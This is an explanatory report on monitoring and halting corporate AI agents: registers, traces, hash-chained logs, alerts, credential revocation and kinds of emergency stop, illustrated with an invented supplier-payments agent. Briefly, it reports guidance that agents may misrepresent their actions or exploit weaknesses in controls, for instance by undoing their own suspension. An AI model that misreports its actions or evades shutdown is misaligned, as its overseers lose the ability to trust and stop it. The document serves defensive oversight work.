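# Board and security oversight of live corporate AI: knowing what the systems are doing and being able to halt them

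## AI systems in daily use and the people who answer for them

Oversight of live corporate AI means knowing what a company's AI systems are doing while they run and being able to halt them. An AI system here means a model together with the ordinary software, data and accounts it uses. Many such systems only produce text, such as a contract summary or a draft reply, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. It may send an email, change a customer's record or pay an invoice. The company that uses the system in its own work is the deployer, and the company that provides the model or AI service is the supplier.

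The people who answer for an agent at the company that deploys it have rarely built it. Directors answer to shareholders for the whole company. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the company's systems and data, has to act when an agent does damage. Both need a rough idea of how an agent is built, because that determines where people can monitor it and where they can stop it.

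### The model and the program around it

An AI agent is built around a model, today usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that takes text in and produces text. By itself, the model cannot make a payment. Joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom lists the other components: external tools, data sources, memory, planning workflows, and privileges to act in other systems. In practice, an agent exercises those privileges through credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program use an account or service.

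The host program connects these parts. It is conventional software that runs the model, holds its accounts and turns its output into actions. Engineers usually call it the "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code, the company's programming product, is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a host program and a model exchange messages. The host program sends the model a task, a list of the available tools and the form of input each one takes. The model sends back either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a supplier's number and an amount. The host program carries out the request, which makes it a tool call, and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request. This repeats until the model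 gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own", and AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* describes the same division of labour for the models that Amazon rents out.

An agent's actions pass through ordinary software, so a programmer can record, refuse or stop them there without understanding how the model works internally. For example, the host program can block a payment no matter how many times the model outputs the instruction to send it.

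Written instructions to a model do not have the force of limits enforced by software. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) classes them as material the model reads, not as enforced permissions. If "Never pay more than $10,000" appears only in the instructions, the model can still exceed that amount, whereas a check in the host program can block the payment. The paper also separates two kinds of enforced restriction that companies tend to group together as "security". A sandbox determines which files, networks and machines an agent can reach, while permissions determine what it may do there without asking. One can fail while the other holds, so an agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete everything in it.

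The host program also affects how well the model works, and perhaps how safely. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 169 programming tasks in which one package of changes to the host program, with the model held fixed, raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of how readily its models attacked systems outside their assigned scope. OpenAI reported that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the host program and instructions it uses for products, compared with its research set-up. That result is preliminary, comes from the developer and concerns a single evaluation, so the multiple is not a reliable guide to other settings. Still, a director can infer rather little about what the system can do from knowing only which model the company uses.

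However, some tools run on the supplier's machines. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and executes code for its customers this way, and one request from a deployer may set off several such operations before any response comes back. The deployer's program can then read what happened, but it usually had no chance to refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also note that tools in general may operate outside the company's monitoring. A company therefore has to know who runs each tool.

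### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that releases 40 supplier payments an hour, averaging $2,500 each, or $100,000 an hour in total. The company's programmers wrote the host program, and the model comes from an outside vendor. The agent has tools to read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders and suppliers' bank details, and release payments. Its credentials are an account in the accounting system and a key to the bank's payment service.

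For each invoice, the model requests the matching order, compares the two, requests the bank details and, if everything agrees, requests the payment. The host program carries out each request. No employee approves the individual payments.

Most of the risk lies in the release tool, the last of the four. Gulf News makes the same distinction between software that checks an invoice and software with authority to pay it. Without the release tool, the agent can only prepare work for someone else to approve.

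### How AI gets into a company

The payments agent had sponsors, programmers and presumably a budget. Much of the AI in a company is adopted less formally, and how it is adopted largely determines who can see it and who can stop it.

| How it arrives | Who runs the model | Who runs the host program | What the company can cut off by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | The company, on machines it controls | The company | Everything |
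| Rented from a supplier | The supplier | The company, or partly the supplier | Its own program, its credentials and its connection to the supplier |
| Embedded in purchased software | The software vendor, or a supplier behind it | The software vendor | The feature, if the vendor offers a setting; otherwise the vendor's access to company data |
| Used by staff without approval | A supplier that management did not choose | The employee or the supplier | Network access and the employee's credentials, once somebody notices |

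In practice, a system can fit more than one row. The payments agent is partly built in-house and partly rented, which is probably typical for a company that writes its own agents.

Embedded AI is easy to overlook because nobody makes a separate decision to buy it. Manjula Talreja, who sits on the boards of several software companies, says in McKinsey's panel discussion *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks* that AI is now in every piece of software, whether companies know it or not. Her claim is sweeping, but a vendor can add an AI feature in a routine update without changing the customer's list of systems. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut the AI off.

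Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* lists AI that staff use without approval among boards' worries going into 2026, and the American directors' association NACD (2026) warns its members of "shadow AI" that bypasses company controls. The term now covers agents that employees build themselves, as well as public chatbots into which they paste documents. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) observes that platforms for building agents have spread across organisations and that the number of uses has grown rapidly with them. An employee in finance may therefore build a time-saving agent on a platform that management pays for, without management knowing that the agent exists.

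Few companies could say how many systems this adds up to. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive of the software vendor ThoughtSpot writes that most large organisations have thousands of models, agents, interfaces and outside services. His company sells software and he gives no count, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

### Who does what

The customary division of duties predates AI agents. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) describes it for boards of medium and large organisations. Directors define the risk appetite, which is how much risk the organisation will take in pursuit of its aims. They agree which senior person owns each risk, require formal reports with measures and tolerances at least quarterly, and talk regularly with the CISO. They do not manage day-to-day operations. The code repeatedly uses the phrase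 "gain assurance", which the UK government defines as gaining and keeping confidence that controls work, often through audits, reviews or outside checks.

The code covers cyber security in general, but it applies reasonably well to agents because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. The manufacturer's board would decide how much the company can bear to lose through a faulty automated process, and would want to know which executive is responsible for keeping losses below that amount. It would not set the payments agent's limit on a single transfer.

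Below the board, many companies follow the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the managers who deliver the company's products and services, including the back office, and they own the risks of their work. On this reading, the payments agent belongs to the head of finance, even though she wrote none of its code and may not know which model it uses. The second line provides expertise, monitoring and challenge, and the IIA names information security as one of its fields. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and independently checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. The IIA revised the model in July 2026 and kept this core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

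A CISO's duties usually span more than one line. Advising finance on the agent's access is second-line work, but a CISO normally also runs round-the-clock detection and response, which is operational. The IIA allows one person to do both, but it treats second-line roles as part of management and never fully independent of it. A CISO who runs the control for halting the payments agent is therefore not independent enough to be the only person vouching for it. An internal auditor can observe a test of the control and report on it to the board, provided the auditor does not also operate the control, because the IIA keeps auditors out of management's decisions and actions to protect their independence.

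Companies should record early who is responsible for each AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents cooperate to approve payments and one payment is made in error. Each agent handled part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error. They therefore advise defining in policy who owns the risk. A company that does so will know who is responsible for the error, even if it never finds the faulty component.

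### Visibility and control

Visibility means knowing which AI systems are running, for whom, with what access, and what they are doing now. A company can know some of this and not the rest. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, gains the agent's excessive privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs record all of this, but the entries look legitimate because the actions ran under the trusted agent's identity. The company can therefore see what was done but is wrong about who was behind it.

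Control also covers several abilities. Narrowing a system removes some of its powers, for instance by letting the payments agent read invoices but not release money. Pausing holds the system where it is, ready to continue. Stopping ends the run and prevents a new one from starting. Restoring means correcting what the system did and resuming the work. Stopping a system fails to undo its effects more often than people expect. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already passed to another system, and that halting changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made.

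A company may be able to monitor its AI agents without being able to stop them. According to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, the security company's product Falcon Guardian could already find the agents running in a customer's business, enforce policies on their actions and detect attacks on them before it gained the ability to terminate a running agent. It is also possible to stop an activity without knowing its source. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), recounts how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. Similarly, a treasurer who notices money leaving in an unusual way could suspend the manufacturer's bank key. This would stop the payments even if the treasurer had never heard of the agent, but it would also stop anything else that used the same key,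 which might include the payroll.

### Why 2026, and where opinions divide

Two events in mid-2026 made stopping AI a practical matter for companies that only use it. In June, by Perez's account, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public one did not return worldwide until 1 July. Any company already using that model lost access through no decision of its own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents inside Hugging Face's systems were its own, and members of Congress responded with bills on kill switches. A kill switch is any means by which authorised people can quickly halt an AI system. By September, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) described the search for them as a race.

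Most of that attention went to the developers of the largest models. A manufacturer that uses a payments agent has a smaller but more immediate problem, because the agent already has access to the company's bank account.

People who have thought about that problem disagree about where to start. Some would first record which AI systems the company has, arguing that it cannot halt or answer for a system it does not know about. Others would start with the off switch, and would trust it only after staff have used it in a test. The main argument for restricting what an agent can reach before it starts is that agents can outpace the people monitoring them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note. Perez regards stopping a system as chiefly a question of who has the authority to order a halt, and on what evidence.

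How much the board should see for itself is also disputed. On the McKinsey panel, Deneen DeFiore, the CISO of United Airlines, described risk frameworks that work in real time, with principles for using AI that a company may revisit weekly or even daily. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, told the same panel that "the board's role is not to manage AI". These two remarks are compatible, but disagreement starts when someone proposes showing directors the live data.

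## The case for one register and one live record of every AI system

People who want oversight to start with complete, current knowledge of AI systems argue that every other control depends on it. A finance director, for example, can hardly decide whether to halt a payments agent without knowing what it has just paid. Dave Chatterjee makes this argument in INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), which defines agent governance as the ability to know, "at any moment", what every agent may do, what it has done and how quickly people can stop it. His first step is an inventory of all agents and their permissions. He thinks most organisations are years away from being able to say what their agents can do right now.

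The register is a maintained list of the company's AI systems, with the owner, purpose and access of each. The live record is made up of traces, each of which lists the model calls, tool calls, approvals and results of one task in time order. A CISO could check the payments agent's permissions in the register and read its traces to see what it did this morning.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

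Companies already review software before they release it. For conventional automation, this review covers most of what the program will do, because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that this no longer holds for agents, because a model chooses the steps in response to inputs that no test covered.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, conclude that a company has to govern agents at runtime, while they are working. An agent may exist for only a single task. If a person must register it first, staff will either skip registration or find it so slow that they run the agent outside the control. A list of approved agents also omits those that staff build without asking. Oswal and Cadeddu put discovery first because checks on identity, permissions and actions work only on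 agents that pass through them.

They work for Aurite AI, which is building a product of this kind, and they claim no measured outcomes. The product is in a few private pilots.

In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise companies to keep a register, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and monitor those agents continuously. They also recommend narrow privileges, human approval for high-impact actions, and limiting agents to low-risk tasks. The guidance therefore supports both the register and the monitoring, but it does not rank them above the other measures or establish that companies should start with them.

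### Finding the agents

No single source lists every agent in a company. Five sources are useful, and each has gaps.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and network logs | Calls to outside models from the company's network | Models running on a laptop; devices outside the office network |
| Account grants | Agents that staff have connected to company email, files or applications | Agents that log in with an employee's own password or a shared key |
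| Cloud inventories | Agents and models running in the company's cloud accounts | Laptops, vendors' software, and cloud accounts that staff opened themselves |
| Device scans | Coding agents, desktop assistants and local models on company machines | Personal devices; agents that run on a vendor's servers |
| Purchasing records | Subscriptions and vendor contracts | Free tools; AI features that a vendor adds to software the company already owns |

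A gateway is a checkpoint that model calls or tool calls must pass through, so that the company can record or refuse them. Its log covers only the traffic sent through it. Network monitoring provides less information about other traffic. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a network monitor detects an encrypted connection to a model service but does not show which program opened it, and the connection often runs over infrastructure shared with unrelated services. Some connections pass through a relay with an innocuous name.

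Scanning the laptop fills part of that gap. The same paper argues that behaviour alone does not identify an agent, because ordinary software can behave the same way, so the scanner has to recognise the program or the remote service. Agents that employees write themselves have no product name and are visible only while they run, in network traffic and configuration. A monthly scan for installed products would probably miss them.

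Oswal and Cadeddu think the hard part is reconciling the sources. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no code library is a much larger problem than an agent that appears in a library but never runs, which is of little concern. They would therefore give investigators a list of where the sources disagree. The reasoning is sensible but untried in their own product, whose scanning software is a tested library that nothing yet runs.

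### Estimating how many agents remain hidden

A company can compare two incomplete searches to estimate roughly how many agents both missed. For example, if it finds 120 agents in gateway logs and 90 in a review of account grants, with 60 on both lists, it has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents.

The standard two-sample estimate, which ecologists use to count wild animals, assumes that the two searches are independent. Appearing on one list then makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. The gateway logs contain 60 of the 90 agents on the second list, or two-thirds. If they also contain two-thirds of all the agents in the company, the total is

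120 × 90 / 60 = 180,

which leaves about 30 that nobody has seen.

The true number is probably higher, because agents hidden from one method tend to be hidden from the other, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. For example, an agent that a salesperson runs at home, on a personal computer and account, does not appear in the gateway log and needs no grant from the company. If there were 60 such agents beyond the 180, neither list would change and the formula would still give 180, although the total would be 240.

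The estimate can also be too high. If staff list one agent under two names and don't match them, the overlap shrinks and the total rises. A CISO who has checked the matching could treat 180 as a cautious minimum, and would learn more from a third search that tends to miss different systems than from repeating the first two.

### What the register holds

An entry for the manufacturer's payments agent might look like this.

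| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Supplier payments agent, version 3.2 |
| Purpose | Pay invoices that match a purchase order |
| Owner | The head of finance, by name, and a deputy |
| Model and supplier | Model name and version; the outside vendor |
| Who runs the host program | The company |
| Tools | Read invoices; look up orders; look up bank details; release payments |
| Credentials | Its own account in the accounting system; its own key to the bank's payment service |
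| Actions it may take alone | Payments of up to $10,000 to listed suppliers |
| Data it handles | Invoices, bank details, names of suppliers' staff |
| Location of traces | Log store run by the security team |
| Means of halting it | Suspend the bank key; stop the host program |
| Last check against live systems | Today, 06:00 |

The last field matters because entries go out of date. Chatterjee describes "autonomy creep", in which a team adds a permission for one piece of work and the agent keeps it for everything else. A form the owner filled in at launch would not show the added permission. The entries for tools and credentials should therefore come from the systems that grant access, while the owner supplies the purpose and confirms the rest.

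The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also use the register to control access, denying it to any agent or key that is not listed. Staff then have a reason to register their agents, since an unregistered one cannot reach the accounting system. The rule works only in systems that check the register, which will rarely include a public website or an employee's own mailbox. Agents that run for only a few minutes need automatic registration. A person would probably approve a type of agent, and the host program would register each copy as it starts.

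### A separate identity and a named owner

Many agents use an employee's personal login or share one account with other agents. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that nobody can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee took an action. Sharing also makes theft worse, because a thief with the common key can pose as any of the agents.

The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. This helps a company both monitor agents and stop them individually. A treasurer could, for example, suspend the payments agent's bank key without stopping payroll.

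Oswal and Cadeddu describe one way to do this for agents that come and go. The computing platform checks facts that the agent cannot choose for itself, such as where its program is running and under which account, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. To cut the agent off for good, the company stops issuing it new credentials. The method needs a small helper program alongside every agent, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.

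Tying an agent's identity to a named person takes less engineering but more upkeep, because somebody has to change the entry when, for example, the head of finance leaves. An agent may also create other agents to handle parts of a task. Each new agent needs an identity linked to the agent that created it, or it can't be traced back to a responsible person.

### What a trace looks like

Suppose the payments agent processes one invoice for $2,480. Its trace might read as follows.

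| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Task starts | Payments agent 3.2; invoice 4417; supplier 318; $2,480 |
| 10:02:12 | Model call | Model requests purchase order 2209 |
| 10:02:13 | Tool call | Order returned: 40 valves, $2,480 |
| 10:02:15 | Model call | Model requests bank details for supplier 318 |
| 10:02:15 | Tool call | Details returned: account ending 6021 |
| 10:02:17 | Model call | Model requests payment of $2,480 to that account |
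| 10:02:17 | Approval | Standing approval 12, head of finance: up to $10,000, listed suppliers |
| 10:02:18 | Tool call | Bank accepts payment; reference B-88134 |
| 10:02:19 | Task ends | Model reports invoice paid |

An investigator can see from the trace that the amounts matched, which account received the money and whose authority covered the payment. If a fraudster had changed the supplier's bank details the day before, the trace would show that the agent paid the account it had on file. The investigator would then look into who changed those details.

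A security team that oversees products from ten vendors needs their traces in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs emit about their own operation, is drafting one. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds fields for each tool call, including the tool's name, input and result.

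The details and the result are optional, and developers have to switch them on. Without them, the trace above would show that the release tool ran at 10:02:18 but not how much it paid or to whom. The April 2026 version also has no standard operation for a person's approval, so a company has to add one itself. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August. A company that adopts them now should expect some field names to change.

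Records of human approval need particular care because the agent's own software often creates them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the message in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no grant covering it. The confirmation proves only that the chat window registered a click under someone's account.

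In Zhao's example, the firm's policy requires that separate server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment before the email goes out. One grant can cover a batch. This matters for an agent that makes 40 payments an hour, because a person who had to approve each one might soon stop reading them first.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

The agencies describe an agent that has broad write access so it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies advise companies to run agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

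Hash-linking helps when someone gains write access anyway. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data in such a way that even a small change to the data gives a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, uses hashes to tie each row of a log to the row before it. For row number *n*,

hash(*n*) = SHA-256 of [hash(*n* − 1), *n*, contents of row *n*],

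where SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes.

If an intruder changes the account number in the payment row, the row no longer matches the hash stored beside it. The intruder can recalculate that hash, but the next row's hash was calculated from the old one, so every later row has to be rewritten too. Someone with full control of the log can do this quickly. The company therefore has to copy the latest hash at intervals to storage the intruder cannot change, so that a rewritten chain will not match the saved copy.

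None of this helps with an action that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident records, lists completeness as a non-goal. If the host program omits a payment, the remaining rows still link together correctly, so the links don't reveal the omission.

*Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the host program was the only writer of the record. The study also ran five host programs through fourteen tasks and gave the records to AI models and a panel of people. These readers could name the fault from the record in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the planted alterations. Zhao reports from the same work that a hash chain over the host program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the host program flagged all 28. The sample is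 small and the errors were planted, but the result suggests that keeping a second log outside the host program helps more than making the host program's own log harder to tamper with.

The manufacturer already has a second record of the agent's most important action, making payments, because the bank keeps its own statement. If the traces show 40 payments in an hour and the statement shows 41, the agent may have paid outside its normal route, the host program may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's key. Giving the agent a key that nobody else holds makes the last explanation much less likely.

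Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that claims about agents are easier to refute than to support. One verified payment without an approval disproves the claim that every payment had an approval, if the log of approvals is complete. Supporting that claim requires independent records that would have shown any exception. A CISO who has only the host program's log should be slow to sign such a statement.

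### Alerts

People cannot keep reading 40 traces an hour for long. The agencies recommend setting rules or baselines of normal behaviour that trigger an alert or a pause when an agent departs from them. They also recommend checking for changes to an agent's privileges and for differences between its stated plan and its actions. For the payments agent, sensible triggers might be a rate well above 40 an hour, a payment to bank details that changed that week, or a tool call from an identity missing from the register.

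Refused actions are informative too. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the system refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt for the operator. Unlike a person, who usually stops after a refusal, an agent may retry thousands of times and fill the log, so the system keeps one row for each type of action. It stores the names of the action's details but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which of them are sensitive.

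A monitor that has stopped working can look the same as one that has found no problems. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a component meant to verify their records checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready, because the status was ready whenever the component found no errors. A company can guard against this by occasionally planting a false record to test the component, or by raising an alert when the number of checked traces falls to zero.

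Somebody also has to act on the alert. If nobody does so for half an hour, the payments agent will release another 20 payments, worth $50,000.

### What the record leaves out and what it costs

A live record of every AI system is hardest to keep for AI embedded in a vendor's software. The vendor runs the host program, and the customer may receive only a note that a feature ran, or nothing. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. Large customers may get more useful answers than small ones. The company can still register the feature, note which of its data the feature can reach, and log access to those data on its own side. These records contain much less than a trace, so it seems to me that the case for a live record holds for agents the company hosts but not for every AI system.

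Full traces also hold personal data. An invoice names people, and an agent that handles customer complaints will record much more sensitive details. OpenTelemetry advises developers not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and costly to store. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a fingerprint of the content, so the company can erase the content itself and still verify the hash chain. It would have to reconcile any erasure with its legal duties to keep logs.

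Storing the payments agent's traces would cost little. Running continuously, the agent would produce about 350,000 traces a year. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, they would take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Storage would cost more for thousands of agents with long tasks, and the agencies warn that the resulting logs are often so repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in them.

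Engineering probably costs more. Oswal and Cadeddu found that an agent needed several times as much code with their controls as without them, although most of that code is reusable. Their checkpoint delays every action, and if it fails, every agent that depends on it stops. They concede that simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. The payments agent has only four tools, but it does not meet these conditions because it pays other companies.

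A company can also have a record of a system's actions without understanding them. The trace for invoice 4417 shows that the model requested a payment after reading the order, but not why it treated the invoice and the order as a match. The agencies recommend that companies log the model's reasoning as well. They also warn that agents can misrepresent their own actions and that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so the logged reasoning needs checking too. Even a perfect trace would not reveal that an attacker had taken over one of the agent's tools, as in the agencies' procurement example.

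The finance team can recall a mistaken payment using the amount, account and time recorded in the trace. But to decide whether the agent can safely start again, the company needs to know what caused the mistake, and somebody may have to rerun the task with different invoices and compare the results to find out.

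## The case for a tested off switch

A complete trace would show the head of finance what the payments agent had paid, but it would not stop the next payment. People who would start with the off switch therefore argue that a company controls a system only if the company can halt it on demand, and that until then it is relying on the system to work as intended.

A stop works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. A CISO can halt an agent whether it has misread an invoice or been compromised by an attacker, as Hugging Face did with the intrusion of July 2026. A stop is also easier to demonstrate than a complete register, since nobody can prove that a register lists every agent. An auditor can watch someone halt the payments agent and then check the bank statement for later payments.

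Halting also puts a ceiling on losses. If an agent makes *r* wrong payments an hour, averaging *v* dollars each, then

loss = *r* × *v* × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect).

For the payments agent, *r* × *v* is at most about $100,000 an hour, so a company that needs 45 minutes for all three steps could lose up to about $75,000. Live records shorten the first step, a good switch shortens the last, and the time taken by the middle one depends on who has authority. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security vendor Checkmarx says someone should be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". His company builds agents with such controls, so he has an interest in promoting this view, but under the formula any time spent in a meeting does add to the possible loss.

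### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Item MANAGE 2.4 of the framework calls for working mechanisms, and for people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. To supersede a system here means to bypass it with something else.

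NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, lists occasions for shutting down an AI system, such as when a risk exceeds the company's tolerance or when nobody can fix an approaching danger in time. The chapter advises companies to review their deactivation thresholds and backup systems regularly, and to work out what else a shutdown would affect. After a shutdown, it advises them to preserve evidence, look for the root cause and apply set criteria before redeploying anything. Another item, on previously unknown risks, tells companies to verify their processes for deactivating systems.

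None of this sets a time limit or describes a test. NIST says that the playbook is not a checklist and that companies may use as much or as little of it as they like. NIST is also revising the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is more general. It requires an organisation to define how it will operate, monitor and repair its AI systems, and to audit its own arrangements, but largely leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate is useful evidence of orderly management, but it does not show that anyone has ever halted the payments agent.

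The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is more direct. In interim advice on agents, it tells organisations that they "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" as soon as someone detects or reports an incident. The NCSC published the advice on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Companies may also need to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agent and its model.

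The NCSC, however, does not treat the switch as a substitute for other safeguards. Its advice begins with how much autonomy an agent needs, and *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) calls this its best step. But Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, warned in an NCSC statement on recent incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. He asked for real-time oversight and clear response plans, which is close to the position of those who put the switch first.

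### Where a stop can take hold

"Pulling the plug" suggests a single plug. An agent has at least seven, and each leaves something running.

| Where | What it halts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Work on one invoice | The next invoice; a tool call already under way |
| The host program | All tasks that the program runs | Separate programs it started; scheduled jobs; payments the bank has accepted |
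| Tool permissions | New use of the payment tool | The agent's other tools, including any that could also move money |
| Credentials | New logins with that account or key | The agent itself; tokens issued earlier; its other credentials |
| Network access | New connections to the bank and other outside services | Programs and files on the machine; work that other systems have accepted |
| The link to the model | New decisions by the model | Actions the host program has already received; any second model it can switch to |
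| The supplier's account | Every system that reaches the model through that account | The agent's credentials; models from other suppliers |

Closing the account, the option in the last row, is the least selective because it might also halt a customer service assistant and a coding tool. It may still leave a model running, since, as Gulf News points out, a provider's control over its own service does not extend to copies of a model that other people operate.

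Disabling the bank key is probably the best first step in stopping the payments agent, because all its payments use that key and no other program holds it. Stopping the host program comes next, because an agent that can no longer pay might still change records in the accounting system. If the company does not know which program is making the payments, it may have to block the whole machine's network access. That can also stop traces from reaching the log store, so the security team needs a separate route for logs.

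According to Turner, the NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls. The switch should therefore be kept where the agent cannot reach it. If the payments agent could use the administrator's account that suspends and restores bank keys, it could undo its own suspension.

### Why a disabled account may keep working

Suspending a credential does not always cut off access immediately. When a program logs in with its account or key, many services give it a token, a temporary pass that it presents with each later request. A common type of token contains an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service that receives the token verifies both and allows the request without checking with the issuer that the account is still active. This is quick and works even when the issuer is offline. But it also means that disabling the account only prevents the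 program from getting new tokens, and the program can keep using its current one until it expires.

Suppose the bank's payment service issues tokens that last an hour. If the treasurer suspends the key just after the agent has obtained a new token, anything that still holds the token could make another 40 payments, worth $100,000 in total. If she acts at a random moment, the token has half an hour left on average, so the average exposure is $50,000. With five-minute tokens, the worst case falls to three or four payments, or about $8,000. The NCSC therefore recommends the shortest workable lifetime.

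Short token lifetimes make the agent return to the issuer more often, and an outage there will halt it sooner. The bank could instead check every request with the issuer, or keep a list of cancelled tokens and refuse them. Either method is faster than waiting for expiry, but the company has to find out whether its bank offers one. If the company runs its own gateway in front of the payment service, it can refuse the requests there without waiting for the bank.

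Disabling a programmer's account will not necessarily disable a permanent key the programmer may have created for testing, and connections that are already open may stay open. The NCSC counts keys, delegated grants and logged-in sessions as part of the damage an agent could do, so the instructions for halting it should list each separately.

### Three kinds of stop

Machine designers have long had to decide whether an emergency stop should cut the power immediately. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts, and the machine comes to rest without controlled braking. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

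An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them according to the hazard. A heavy roller may need power to brake, so cutting the power immediately could keep it turning for longer. Category 2 is suitable for ordinary pauses but not for emergency stops, because it leaves the machine powered and a fault could set it moving again.

Credentials are to an agent roughly what power is to a machine. A category 0 stop corresponds to ending the host program and suspending every credential at once. In a category 1 stop, the agent finishes the current invoice, records the result and then loses its access. A pause button that leaves the bank key active is a category 2 stop, which would not qualify as an emergency stop under the machine-safety standard.

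The choice of stop affects how accurate the company's records are afterwards. In the trace of invoice 4417, the model requested the payment at 10:02:17, the bank accepted it a second later, and the task ended at 10:02:19. A category 0 stop between 10:02:17 and 10:02:19 could leave a payment that the bank has accepted but the company's records do not show as complete. If the agent restarted from those records, it might pay the invoice twice.

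At 40 invoices an hour, the agent starts one every 90 seconds, so a stop at a random moment would fall within those two seconds about one time in 45. Waiting for the current invoice to finish takes at most eight seconds and allows at most one more payment, of up to $10,000. The company may prefer to wait if the fault is mild, but if an attacker controls the host program, the company cannot rely on that program to finish anything properly and should cut access immediately.

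The aim in both cases is a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work. Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses the same term for high-risk systems. The comparison with machines is limited, however, because cutting an agent's access does not recall the payments it has already sent.

### A full stop of the payments agent

Suppose an alert at 14:00 shows that the agent has been paying suppliers whose bank details changed at 13:00. The security team's duty analyst has the authority to halt the agent.

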